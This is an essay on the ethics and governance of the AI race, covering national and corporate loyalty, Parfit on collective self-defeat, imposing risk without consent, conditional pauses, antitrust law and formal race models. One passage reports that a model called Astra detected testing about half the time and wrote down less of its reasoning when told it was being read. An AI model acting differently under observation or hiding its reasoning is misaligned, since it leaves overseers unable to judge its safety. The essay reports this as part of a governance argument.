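Citizens pay taxes to their government, obey its laws and sometimes fight for it, and they expect it to give them protection that nobody else will. A president who let a hostile power dominate the country because this made the world slightly safer would seem to have betrayed them. Still, a duty to put one's own people first has limits. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes the common view that a parent should save their own child from harm even if a stranger faces a somewhat greater harm, but should save a stranger's life rather than spare the child a bruise.

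Company directors have legal duties too. In 2010 a court in Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, ruled against the founders of the classified-ads site Craigslist. They had tried to weaken a minority shareholder, eBay, to protect the site's culture of public service. The court held that directors of a for-profit company cannot justify such a measure by a purpose other than the company's value to its shareholders.

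Courts seldom second-guess a decision that directors made honestly, carefully and without a personal stake in it, so a board that delayed releasing a model to avoid lawsuits or keep its customers' trust would probably not be held liable. Directors' duties can also require attention to safety. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board seemed to have had no system for overseeing food safety.

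Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires their directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Directors of such a company therefore cannot claim that the law makes them race their competitors. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity, so its directors could defend giving up profit for safety as part of their job. But the law does not set how much weight each interest should get, and only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over the balance, so the public cannot use the law to make a company stop racing.

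Founders and researchers also have ambitions of their own. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler argues that people may, but need not, give their own projects more weight than an impartial observer would. This permission ends when the loss to others exceeds the person's own sacrifice by more than some multiple, which Scheffler does not specify. Even if a founder could count the loss of a life's work as heavily as the deaths of a million strangers, the permission would not cover adding one percentage point to the risk of human extinction, because that means 80 million expected deaths among the world's eight billion people.

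Shelly Kagan's well-known objection to Scheffler is that if people may keep $10,000 that would have saved a stranger, the same permission seems to let them kill a stranger to get $10,000. Most people would reply that there is a separate rule against harming others, and that Scheffler's permission only covers refusing to help. On that view, a programmer may spend a career working on video games instead of malaria, but needs a different defence for work that endangers people.

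### How far loyalty reaches

Robert Goodin argues in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988) that special duties are general duties that people have divided up. If a swimmer gets into trouble off a crowded beach, 40 rescuers may get in each other's way, or each may leave it to the others, so it works better to appoint a lifeguard. Similarly, everyone needs protection, and it works better to make each state responsible for some people. On this view, a president's duty to Americans comes from a claim to protection that everybody has. The president may therefore concentrate on protecting Americans, but may not make them safer by putting people in other countries in more danger.

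Goodin also points out that states often have to treat foreigners *better* than their own citizens. A government may tax and conscript its own people but not its neighbour's, and it has more freedom to pollute a river that stays inside its borders than one that flows into another country. The shared risks of AI cross borders, like pollution in the second river.

Many people would reject Goodin's account. Parents do not love their children because society has assigned the children to them, and a patriot may think a shared history matters in itself. If so, American and Chinese officials may have basic duties that really do conflict. But few people think even the deepest loyalty permits everything. Most would let a father spend all his savings on his daughter's operation but not steal another child's medicine for her.

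Joseph Heath draws a similar line for companies in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014). He argues that society lets companies pursue profit because competition under the right conditions makes people better off. A company may therefore undercut a rival and drive it out of business, because customers gain from lower prices. But it may not get ahead by dumping waste in a river, because it then profits by leaving other people to deal with the pollution. A developer that skips tests to launch a month early likewise gains by endangering people who are neither its customers nor its rivals. Heath adds that companies should not oppose regulation meant to correct such market failures.

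A developer may reply that it would go bankrupt if it ran the tests and its rivals did not. That is a good reason to want a law requiring all developers to run them, but it does not reduce the danger to outsiders.

### Loyalty as a reason for safety

A shared risk threatens one's own side too, so loyalty can be a reason for caution, although people usually appeal to it in favour of speed. One extra percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, including 3.4 million among the 340 million Americans. Even a president who cared only about Americans would have to take those 3.4 million deaths into account.

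The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million when it decides which safety measures are worth their cost. At that rate, avoiding the extra percentage point of risk would be worth about $44 trillion to Americans alone, well over a year of the country's output. A company valued at $1.5 trillion that counted only the possible loss of its own value would value avoiding the same risk at $15 billion. Although its shareholders would die too, a company loyal only to their financial interests therefore has a far weaker reason for caution than a government loyal to its citizens.

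Even given the larger figure, a loyal president might be right to race, because the protection from Chinese domination that racing gave Americans might outweigh the danger it put them in.

### Two parents and two governments

A duty that requires both governments to race is odd, even when racing is better for each government's own citizens whatever the rival does. Parfit shows why with a case about two parents who cannot communicate. Each can either help their own child or give the other's child somewhat more help. In the table, helping one's own child is worth 1 to that child, and helping the other's child is worth 2. These numbers are illustrative, since Parfit only ranks the outcomes.

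| | B helps B's child | B helps A's child |
|---|---|---|
| A helps A's child | A's child 1, B's child 1 | A's child 3, B's child 0 |
| A helps B's child | A's child 0, B's child 3 | A's child 2, B's child 2 |

Whatever B does, A's child gets 1 more if A helps A's own child, and the same is true for B. So if both parents help their own children, each child gets 1, when each could have had 2. Neither parent is selfish or has made a mistake. Parfit calls a theory "directly collectively self-defeating" if the aims it gives each person are worse achieved when everyone follows it successfully than when nobody does.

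He extends the case to lawyers who choose on behalf of two prisoners, and then to governments that put their own citizens first. He says it makes no difference whether people give priority to themselves or to somebody else.

An AI race could easily have this structure. Suppose that a government that races makes its own people safer from domination by three percentage points and the other side's people less safe by three. It also adds one point of shared risk for everybody. Compared with mutual restraint, the danger to each people changes as follows, so lower numbers are better:

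| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 0, B 0 | A +4, B −2 |
| A races | A −2, B +4 | A +2, B +2 |

Each government protects its citizens better by racing, whatever the other does. But when both race, their competitive gains cancel out and the shared risks add up, so the citizens of both countries are in more danger than if both governments had held back.

Such results don't undermine pure self-interest as a theory, because it only claims to tell each person what is best for that person. Parfit thinks they are a problem for morality, because morality is supposed to tell us how we should all act. He therefore revises it to cover cases where everyone would serve their own people better if nobody gave their own people priority. Ideally, everyone should then stop giving that priority. In practice, each party should stop if it believes that enough others will.

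"Enough" means the smallest number of cooperators at which each does better by its own people than if nobody had cooperated. With two governments, that number is two. Suppose instead that there are five governments, that each racer's three-point gain comes equally from the other four, and that each racer still adds one point of shared risk. If all five race, each population faces five extra points of danger. If two hold back, their populations each face 5.25 points, which is worse. If three hold back, their populations each face 3.5 points, so three is enough.

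Each of those three could still cut the danger to its own people to 1.5 points by going back to racing. Following Parfit's rule is therefore a moral requirement rather than a matter of self-interest, and a government that broke it would be free-riding on the others' restraint.

The rule is much weaker than impartiality. It applies only where the people of every cooperating side would be better off, so Americans would not have to accept a loss because the Chinese stood to gain more. Parfit even exempts some parents. A parent who could let their own child die to save three of a stranger's children might have to be someone who did not really love the child, and it is better on the whole that parents love their children. He sees no such excuse for governments, which should be able to stop putting their own citizens first when that is better for all the citizens concerned.

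Parfit adds that if the two sides can talk, ordinary morality already points towards his revision. The best thing each parent can do for their own child is to promise not to favour that child, on condition that the other parent promises the same. A president could defend such an agreement to voters solely by its benefits to them.

### Whether a self-defeating duty has to change

Hammerton's *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat* (2020) defends Parfit's solution and discusses a case that extends the problem from loyalties to prohibitions. Charlie and Debbie have a powerful urge to kill, and each will kill three children unless something stops them. Each has one dose of a drug that prevents one killing if they take it themselves and two if they give it to the other. If each cares most about not being a killer, they both take their own dose and kill two children each, when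 they would have killed one each by swapping doses.

Two AI companies could be in a similar position if each cared most about preventing its own system from causing a disaster. Each might keep its safety researchers working on its own model even when their results would have helped the other company more. Both models would then be more dangerous than they needed to be.

Critics could say that Parfit added a rule just to handle awkward cases. Hammerton replies that moral theories often need small repairs, and that this repair has a deeper rationale because it corrects a habit of considering what each person does but not what people do together. He also notes that several philosophers think ordinary morality already contains rules that prevent self-defeat, and that Parfit conceded a good deal to them. If they are right, a government that races when both peoples would be safer without a race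 has misunderstood its existing duties.

Mark Budolfson (2024) disputes the assumption behind the whole argument, that an acceptable morality can never be collectively self-defeating. *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating*, published in Campbell and Torpman's edited collection *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change* (2024), gives several examples, including a stampeding crowd. Nobody would get hurt if everyone stopped at once, but they won't, and anyone who stops alone will be badly injured for nothing. Each person therefore ought to keep running, even though they would all be better off if everyone stopped.

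In another example, 1,000 people in separate booths choose between A and B. If all choose A, each gets 99 units of good, and if all choose B, each gets 100. If they split, anyone who chose A gets 10 and anyone who chose B loses 100,000. Budolfson thinks each person should choose A, because B risks a catastrophe for one extra unit and everyone can see that the others will reason the same way. So even well-informed people who do what they should can end up with less good than they could have had. The example also counts against Parfit's claim that theories that give everyone common aims are immune to this problem.

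Parfit's practical rule still holds in these cases, because it never asks anyone to cooperate without enough others, and nobody in the stampede expects enough others to cooperate. But his reason for the rule is weaker. If morality can sometimes lead everyone to a worse result, an argument for restraint has to show that two loyal governments each have a duty to hold back, not just that both would do better if they did.

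Budolfson discusses a pollution case in which each person gains by polluting, but all are worse off when everyone does. He says that if individuals ought to cut their emissions, the reason must be something other than this self-defeat, such as that their emissions wrongly harm people. A developer might likewise have to hold back because of what it is doing to others, whatever its rivals do.

### Grave risk without consent

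A man who points a revolver with one loaded chamber at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger has wronged the stranger even if the gun does not fire. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a principle that fits this judgment: people have a right not to be put in danger by others, although other considerations can sometimes override it. A test pilot may accept a chance of dying that an airline could never impose on its passengers.

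Because this constraint is agent-relative, a company cannot excuse a 10% risk from its own system just by saying that somebody else's would carry 20%. It could argue that people would consent to the risk if they understood the alternative, as bus passengers would want a sober stranger to take the wheel from a drunk driver. But unlike the sober stranger, a new competitor may not displace anyone.

Some AI developers have themselves estimated the danger to others. Infobae's *¿Puede detenerse la inteligencia artificial?* (2026) reports that Amodei had put the chance of things going very badly at between 10% and 25%. Holod's *СМИ* (2025), a Russian report on an Axios article, gives Musk's estimate of the chance of humanity's destruction as 20%. The founders of Axios asked readers whether they would board a plane with such odds, or build one and let other people board it. The second question concerns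 consent, but the comparison is too favourable to the developers, because the people exposed to the risk from AI never chose to take it.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 over this kind of gamble. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reprints his announcement on X, in which he said that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Infobae reported that the post had more than 150 million views.

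Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the researcher who quit Anthropic had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead, although he feared that pressure to race would make it cut corners later. He thought his colleagues understood the stakes and felt they had to go first because nobody else would act responsibly. He objected that this was a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, takes his point to be that private companies should not make such a decision alone, an objection that would apply even to a very careful company.

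Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Anthropic officially responded that it had always been open about "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks" and that its safeguards were among the strongest in the industry (CBS News, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*).

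Neither Hubinger's figure nor Amodei's measures the risk that Anthropic itself imposes on people. Hubinger's covers AI from every developer, and Amodei's seems to include disasters short of extinction. But a company responsible for only a tenth of a 10% risk of extinction would still account for one percentage point, or 80 million expected deaths.

In IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*, Amodei says he agrees with Coxon much more than he disagrees. But he now resists giving a single number for the odds, because he thinks they depend on what companies and governments do. That may well be true, but it does not answer Coxon, because whoever makes those choices also chooses how much danger everyone else faces.

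Coxon himself does not treat the constraint as final. In WYSO's *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (2026), he said his choice was between staying to help things go well and wanting "no part in this", and that colleagues who stayed to work on safety might be correct. By November he was less sure and was weighing the impact of staying, which he would not need to do if he thought taking part was simply wrong. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* quotes him as saying that he might have had more impact by staying, and that he might even go back.

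Coxon's finances also attracted attention. He had left Anthropic two months before his shares there would have vested, but he kept his shares in OpenAI. When the Stanford political scientist Rob Reich pressed him about the OpenAI shares, he called them "blood money". He later pledged to donate his equity, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. The shares may affect how much people trust Coxon, but they don't affect whether he is right about consent.

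### Whether all progress imposes risk

Developers can reasonably reply that cars, aeroplanes and power stations have all killed people who never agreed to the danger, and that a rule requiring everyone's permission would have let a single person veto any of them. Hansson accepts that such a rule would make social life impossible. He proposes instead that people may expose someone to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

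Traffic roughly passes this test. Pedestrians face some danger from other people's cars, but they also benefit from ambulances and deliveries. The law sets speed limits, and insurers pay many of the victims. Superintelligence could bring much larger benefits, but a person in a poor country has no guarantee of a share in them, and nobody could compensate the victims of extinction.

The size of the risk matters too. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a one in 10,000 annual risk of death as about the most that an industry should impose on any member of the public for the good of society. A 10% risk of death over a decade is about one in 100 each year, a hundred times that limit. Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, told ABC News that people tolerate significant failures of AI but not crashes of commercial airliners.

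Someone with a fatal illness never agreed to wait for a cure, and might gladly accept a 10% risk for the chance of one. But a patient who chooses a dangerous operation cannot choose it for everyone else in the hospital. The limit on endangering others also distinguishes launching a dangerous system, which creates a danger, from waiting, which leaves people with an illness the developer did not cause. People who count only lives saved and lost would reject that distinction, and for them the case for waiting has to rest on how many lives would be saved and lost.

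Eight billion people cannot each give permission, so the nearest substitute is a decision by institutions that answer to them. Amodei seems to accept part of this. In CBS News' *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends so much time warning*, he agreed with an interviewer that AI development "is an experiment", and he later told CNN that the technology "belongs to all of us". Doctors may not experiment on people without their informed consent and must let them withdraw, but nobody can withdraw from the experiment of AI development.

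Electing a government that told the companies to press ahead could at most count as consent by Americans, who are about 4% of the people at risk. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, asked countries that same week for "cast-iron guarantees" on the safety of AI.

The constraint is much weaker when the risks are small. If a training run raised the chance of extinction by one in a million, the expected deaths would be 8,000, but each person's extra risk would be about that of travelling a few hundred kilometres by car, which most people accept for a modest benefit. Hubinger considers the risk from present models low, and Coxon says today's AI is safe to use, so neither gives much reason to think existing products violate the constraint. The comparison with cars and aeroplanes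 fails for a developer that expects its next systems to improve themselves into superintelligence and puts the chance of killing everyone at one in ten.

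## The case for restraint on condition that others match it

A developer may agree that nobody should endanger the public for commercial advantage and still object to being the only one that stops. It would lose customers to its rivals, and most of the danger would remain because they would carry on. Supporters of conditional restraint accept that a competitor can justifiably refuse to stop alone, but think it should stop if its rivals do.

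*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes an essay on AI that designs its own successors, in which Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company gains by racing ahead once its rivals have stopped, so matching their restraint takes more than self-interest. But it is less demanding than impartial morality, which can require a company to hold back even while others race.

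### Hobbes and Gauthier

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that it is dangerous to be the first to carry out a bargain when nobody can force the other side to keep it. Whoever performs first "does but betray himself to his enemy", because words are too weak to restrain ambition and greed. A company that stopped training today in return for a rival's promise to stop next month would be taking that risk.

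Hobbes thought people must always want peace, whatever others do, and be willing, "when others are so too", to give up as much freedom as peace requires. They have to act on this only when it is safe, but anyone who has enough assurance that others will keep the rules, and still breaks them, is choosing war. To provide that assurance, he proposed a ruler strong enough to punish anyone who broke an agreement. The US government could do this for American companies, but the United States and China have no ruler above them.

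David Gauthier tried to show in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that cooperation can be rational even without a ruler. He compared two dispositions. A "straightforward maximiser" always does whatever benefits her most, given what others do. A "constrained maximiser" cooperates only with people she expects to cooperate in return. If everyone could see everyone else's disposition, constrained maximisers would cooperate with one another, and straightforward maximisers would miss out because nobody would cooperate with them.

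Gauthier's argument depends on how often people misjudge each other. In the original prisoner's dilemma, a competitor scores 3 for mutual restraint, 4 for racing alone, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint alone. Suppose half of all competitors are constrained maximisers, and two of them recognise each other 80% of the time. If a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one 10% of the time, and both sides race in all other cases, the constrained maximiser averages 2.3 and the straightforward one 2.1. If the fooling rate rises to 30%, the averages swap. In this example, recognition has to be more than four times as common as deception for constrained maximisers to do better. A company that wants the benefits of cooperation therefore has a selfish reason to let rivals see what it is doing.

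But once a rival has stopped, a company would do better still by secretly starting again. Gauthier replied that if having a disposition is rational, acting on it is rational too. Parfit and others disagreed, because someone can have good reason to become a person who keeps promises and still gain nothing by keeping a particular promise. A company's disposition is also less stable than a person's, since a new board or chief executive can change it.

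### A trigger, inspections and a response to cheating

Anthropic said in its essay that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. OpenAI's promise in its charter fails this test. OpenAI undertook to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first, but it specified only that a typical trigger "might be" a better-than-even chance of success within two years. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) points out that nobody can accuse OpenAI of changing its criteria, because the charter sets no firm ones.

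Felstead also describes a more specific scheme, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Under it, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and other developers learn of the result. All of them stop work on similar models and resume only when they have met agreed safety thresholds.

That trigger is only as reliable as the tests. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI's model Astra detected about half the time that researchers were testing it, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe. An agreement would therefore need a rule for inconclusive results as well as for failures.

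Rivals must also be able to see whether a company has stopped. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, points out that a data centre training a new model looks exactly the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Somebody therefore has to inspect the data centre from inside.

Finally, cheating must leave a company worse off than keeping the agreement. Suppose two companies agree to hold back for a year and collect the payoffs above every month. A company that cheats gets 4 a month until its rival notices and races too, then 2 a month. If it keeps the agreement, it gets 3 a month. It therefore gains by cheating only if its rival takes more than six months to notice. If its lead lasted after the rival resumed racing, it would gain even if it were caught sooner.

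Returning to racing immediately could be a mistake, though. Askell and colleagues note that companies may misread each other's actions or unintentionally fall short of an agreement, and that some forgiveness can keep one error from starting a cycle of distrust. Demanding an inspection might be a better first response.

### Amodei's three-step plan

Amodei proposed his plan in September 2026 and said that its three steps need not happen strictly in order. In the first step, each frontier developer would admit a permanent team of embedded evaluators from an outside body such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its training process and its finished products. The Indian Express reports that they would have desks, badges, company laptops and mostly the same permissions as the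 company's own risk assessors.

Admitting evaluators is the only step in the plan that Anthropic promised to take whatever its rivals did, and Amodei called on governments to require it of other developers. A company gives up much less by admitting evaluators than by slowing down, and doing so gives rivals a way to check any later promise to slow down.

In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on how fast they advance. They could set a checkpoint, for example. In an example from the law firm Holland & Knight, once a model can exploit software flaws by itself at a certain success rate, its developer would have to show that it meets set alignment standards before developing it further or releasing it. Companies could also limit the computing power they use, the kinds of training runs they carry out, or the use of AI to improve AI.

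The third step is for the United States and other democracies to seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei suggests four levels of agreement. Governments could start by banning the use of AI to help make biological weapons, then require tests of powerful models before release, then limit how fast AI can improve itself. The last level is a full pause, which he considers unlikely because it would be extremely hard to verify.

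According to The Indian Express, Amodei says that American companies should not slow down by themselves while Chinese laboratories are free to advance. Yet under the second step they could slow down before China had agreed to anything. He reconciles the two with chip controls and better protection against theft, which he hopes will stop China from catching up in the meantime. His condition is therefore that no rival can use the slowdown to get ahead. That condition would be met if a rival restrained itself or if it were unable to go faster, but the Chinese government has no reason to regard the latter as cooperation.

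Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all developers to stop their largest training runs for six months. Models then could not act coherently by themselves or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. Studying them to learn about the dangers of later models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he argues, researchers could learn so much from existing models that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Felstead argues instead that no developer paused in 2023 because none could be confident the others would follow. Both reasons matter, because even a pause that everyone joins is worth little if researchers cannot use the time.

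The other companies' leaders endorsed less than headlines suggested. Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier," but his one definite commitment was that OpenAI would admit evaluators with employee-like access, the step in the plan that requires no slowdown. Musk wrote only "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* judges that neither man fully endorsed the plan. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support, and *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) says that all three endorsed "variations" on it. None of them named a rate of progress that his company would not exceed.

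### What makes cooperation likelier

In 2019 Askell and colleagues listed five factors that make companies likelier to cooperate on safety. Amodei's plan has something to offer on each.

| Factor | Meaning | Related part of Amodei's case |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each side is more confident that the others will cooperate | Evaluators check what companies do |
| Shared upside | Mutual cooperation is worth more | Researchers can now make good use of extra time |
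| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs less | Chip controls limit how far China could get ahead |
| Low advantage | Defecting while others cooperate gains less | Regulation would cover unwilling American companies |
| Shared downside | Mutual defection is worse | Recent incidents show what a race could lead to |

The plan builds the most trust between companies that admit evaluators. It builds much less between the United States and China, and chip controls undermine that trust. The controls reduce the risk to the United States of holding back alone but increase the risk to China, which would fall further behind a rival that already had better chips.

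All five factors depend on what each side believes, so evidence can change them, just as rewards and penalties can. If rivals overestimate how far their interests conflict, correcting that mistake could on its own make cooperation rational. Askell and colleagues also stress that companies can agree on a minimum level of safety and still compete on everything else.

### The antitrust problem

An agreement between AI companies to slow down may be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's main law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, a test called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, regardless of the companies' justification. These usually include agreements to restrict output, and a joint promise to develop and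 release AI models more slowly looks very much like one.

A safety argument might fail even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that such bidding would lead to dangerous work. The Court called this defence a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not the companies' customers. Even so, the companies would risk years of litigation and damages of three times the loss they caused.

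Much depends on how companies arrange the pause. Felstead assesses four versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme.

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, since there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to stop when a model fails its tests | High, since it openly restricts output |
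| Mutual auditor | Each developer signs separately with the same auditor, which tells them when to stop | Lower than for a joint contract, but one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| Legal requirement | The law tells developers when to stop | None |

Companies that want to cooperate could make their conditional promises believable through commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties, but a plaintiff would use those same measures as evidence of an unlawful agreement.

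CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, also thinks that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. Altman's view that companies can begin without an exemption is much easier to defend for evaluators and shared research than for a joint limit on the pace of development. Holland & Knight also distinguishes companies that fund safety research together but set their own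 timelines from companies that slow down collectively.

On 18 September four paying users of chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI sued the companies in a federal court in California. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that their complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, and they cite his request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. They want triple damages and an injunction on behalf of all paying subscribers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, they accept that development needs to slow down for safety, but say that a private agreement replaces "individual accountability" with "collective restraint".

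No ruling had been publicly reported by early December 2026. The companies can argue that they agreed with an essay without agreeing to restrict output, especially since nobody named a limit. Their endorsements were weak commitments because they were vague, and that vagueness may help the companies in court.

Congress could remove the legal problem by requiring a slowdown, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. That would also solve Hobbes's problem within the United States, since no American company would have to go first. In November Amodei outlined a law that would let the government block unsafe models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the law might also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have gone further with a bill that would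 permanently ban superintelligence, but it has not become law. An antitrust waiver would be a smaller change, but PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* says that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have asked whether it would make the largest developers even stronger.

### Whether the condition is an excuse

If every company says it will stop when the others do, they can all carry on indefinitely while claiming to favour restraint. A condition can also lower standards. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. If two companies had such a rule, a lapse at one could weaken safety at both.

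A defender can reply that the condition excuses a company only from steps that would do it great harm or achieve nothing if it took them alone. The company must still admit evaluators, say what evidence would make it stop, and ask its rivals to agree. Hobbes required people to seek peace even when they could not safely disarm, and Regan's utilitarians must find out who is willing to cooperate before they decide what to do. On this view, a company has a real excuse for not doing more only once it has done all this and found no partners.

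Anthropic does fairly well by this standard, although Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that evaluators have received all the access companies promised. Its position on a full pause is less clear. In its essay on self-improving AI, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if others verifiably did. But two of the three reasons Amodei gives for rejecting a pause would still apply if every rival joined, so rivals' refusal may not be the only obstacle.

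These arguments will not satisfy someone who thinks that a company wrongs people by putting them in grave danger. On that view, the company must stop whether or not its competitors do, just as a drunk driver must pull over even if other drunk drivers stay on the road.

### Who gains from a joint slowdown

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that Amodei's proposals would protect large companies such as Anthropic because new ones could not afford to comply with demanding rules. The New Indian Express similarly says that checkpoints would freeze the companies' ranking on the day the rules took effect. It cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually get control of their regulation and use it for their own benefit.

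The effect on developers' rankings depends on the rule. The leader keeps its lead if everyone has to advance at the same limited rate, but the others can catch up if the leader has to wait at a checkpoint that only it has reached. Lawmakers could spare small companies most of the cost by applying the rules only to developers of the most capable models. The New Indian Express itself sees a weakness in the theory that Anthropic has captured its regulators, because the Pentagon blacklisted the company in March.

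A slowdown could be worthwhile even if it made Anthropic richer. An ordinary cartel benefits its members at their customers' expense, but a slowdown that prevented a disaster would also benefit people who never use AI. The companies' financial interest is still a good reason not to let them write its terms alone.

### Who should set the pace

Karpf, who doubts that the industry should police itself, points out that supervisors have power inside banks because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who work at Anthropic by invitation have neither advantage. If they earn much less than the engineers they work beside, he expects them to apply for jobs there, and if Anthropic's backers pay them equally well, they are hardly independent. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at its client, the energy company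 Enron.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". They still propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides real leadership.

Experience in other industries supports Karpf's point about government power. Askell and colleagues compare two American self-regulation programmes, the nuclear industry's, in which the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects plants, and the chemical industry's, called Responsible Care. Experts generally consider the nuclear programme more successful. One likely reason is that a government agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can monitor it and impose meaningful penalties.

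Amodei largely agrees about the goal. In his September essay he called regulation of all American frontier developers the most effective way to slow down, because it would cover companies that refused to cooperate. He wanted voluntary measures to proceed alongside it because legislation takes time and AI is advancing quickly. In the meantime, even evaluators without legal powers may notice and report a broken promise, so Karpf's objection does not show that they are useless. But as long as a company can withdraw evaluators' access, its rivals have only weak grounds for trusting it enough to slow down themselves.

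## Whether greater shared danger slows a race

Amodei's plan relies partly on fear. The hope is that if recent incidents show every developer and government what a race could lead to, each will be more willing to hold back when the others do. Economists and philosophers who have studied AI races with simplified mathematical games disagree about whether this hope is justified. In some of their models a bad enough disaster stops the race, but in another the size of the disaster makes no difference.

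### Skill, safety and enmity

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which became a journal article in 2016. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, or skill at building AI, which is a random number between 0 and *µ*. Each also chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. The team with the highest capability minus safety level finishes first. Its AI works with probability equal to the winning team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

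A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. Enmity measures how agent-relative the teams' aims are. At 0, they all want the same thing, which is for somebody to build AI safely. At 1, each team cares only about its own success and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A team can also have some enmity for an agent-neutral reason, if it sincerely believes the world would be worse off under its rival.

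Suppose there are two teams, and neither knows how capable either of them is. Both choose the same *s*, so each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, because it matters who wins only if the AI works. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it *ε*/2. Neither team wants to change its safety level when the gain equals the cost:

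*s × e ÷ µ = ½, so s = µ ÷ 2e*

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(2*e*), or zero if *µ* is at least 2*e*. With *µ* and *e* both at 1, it is 50%. Halving the enmity, *e*, reduces it to zero. Doubling *µ* does too, because skill then matters so much that a team gains little by skimping on safety.

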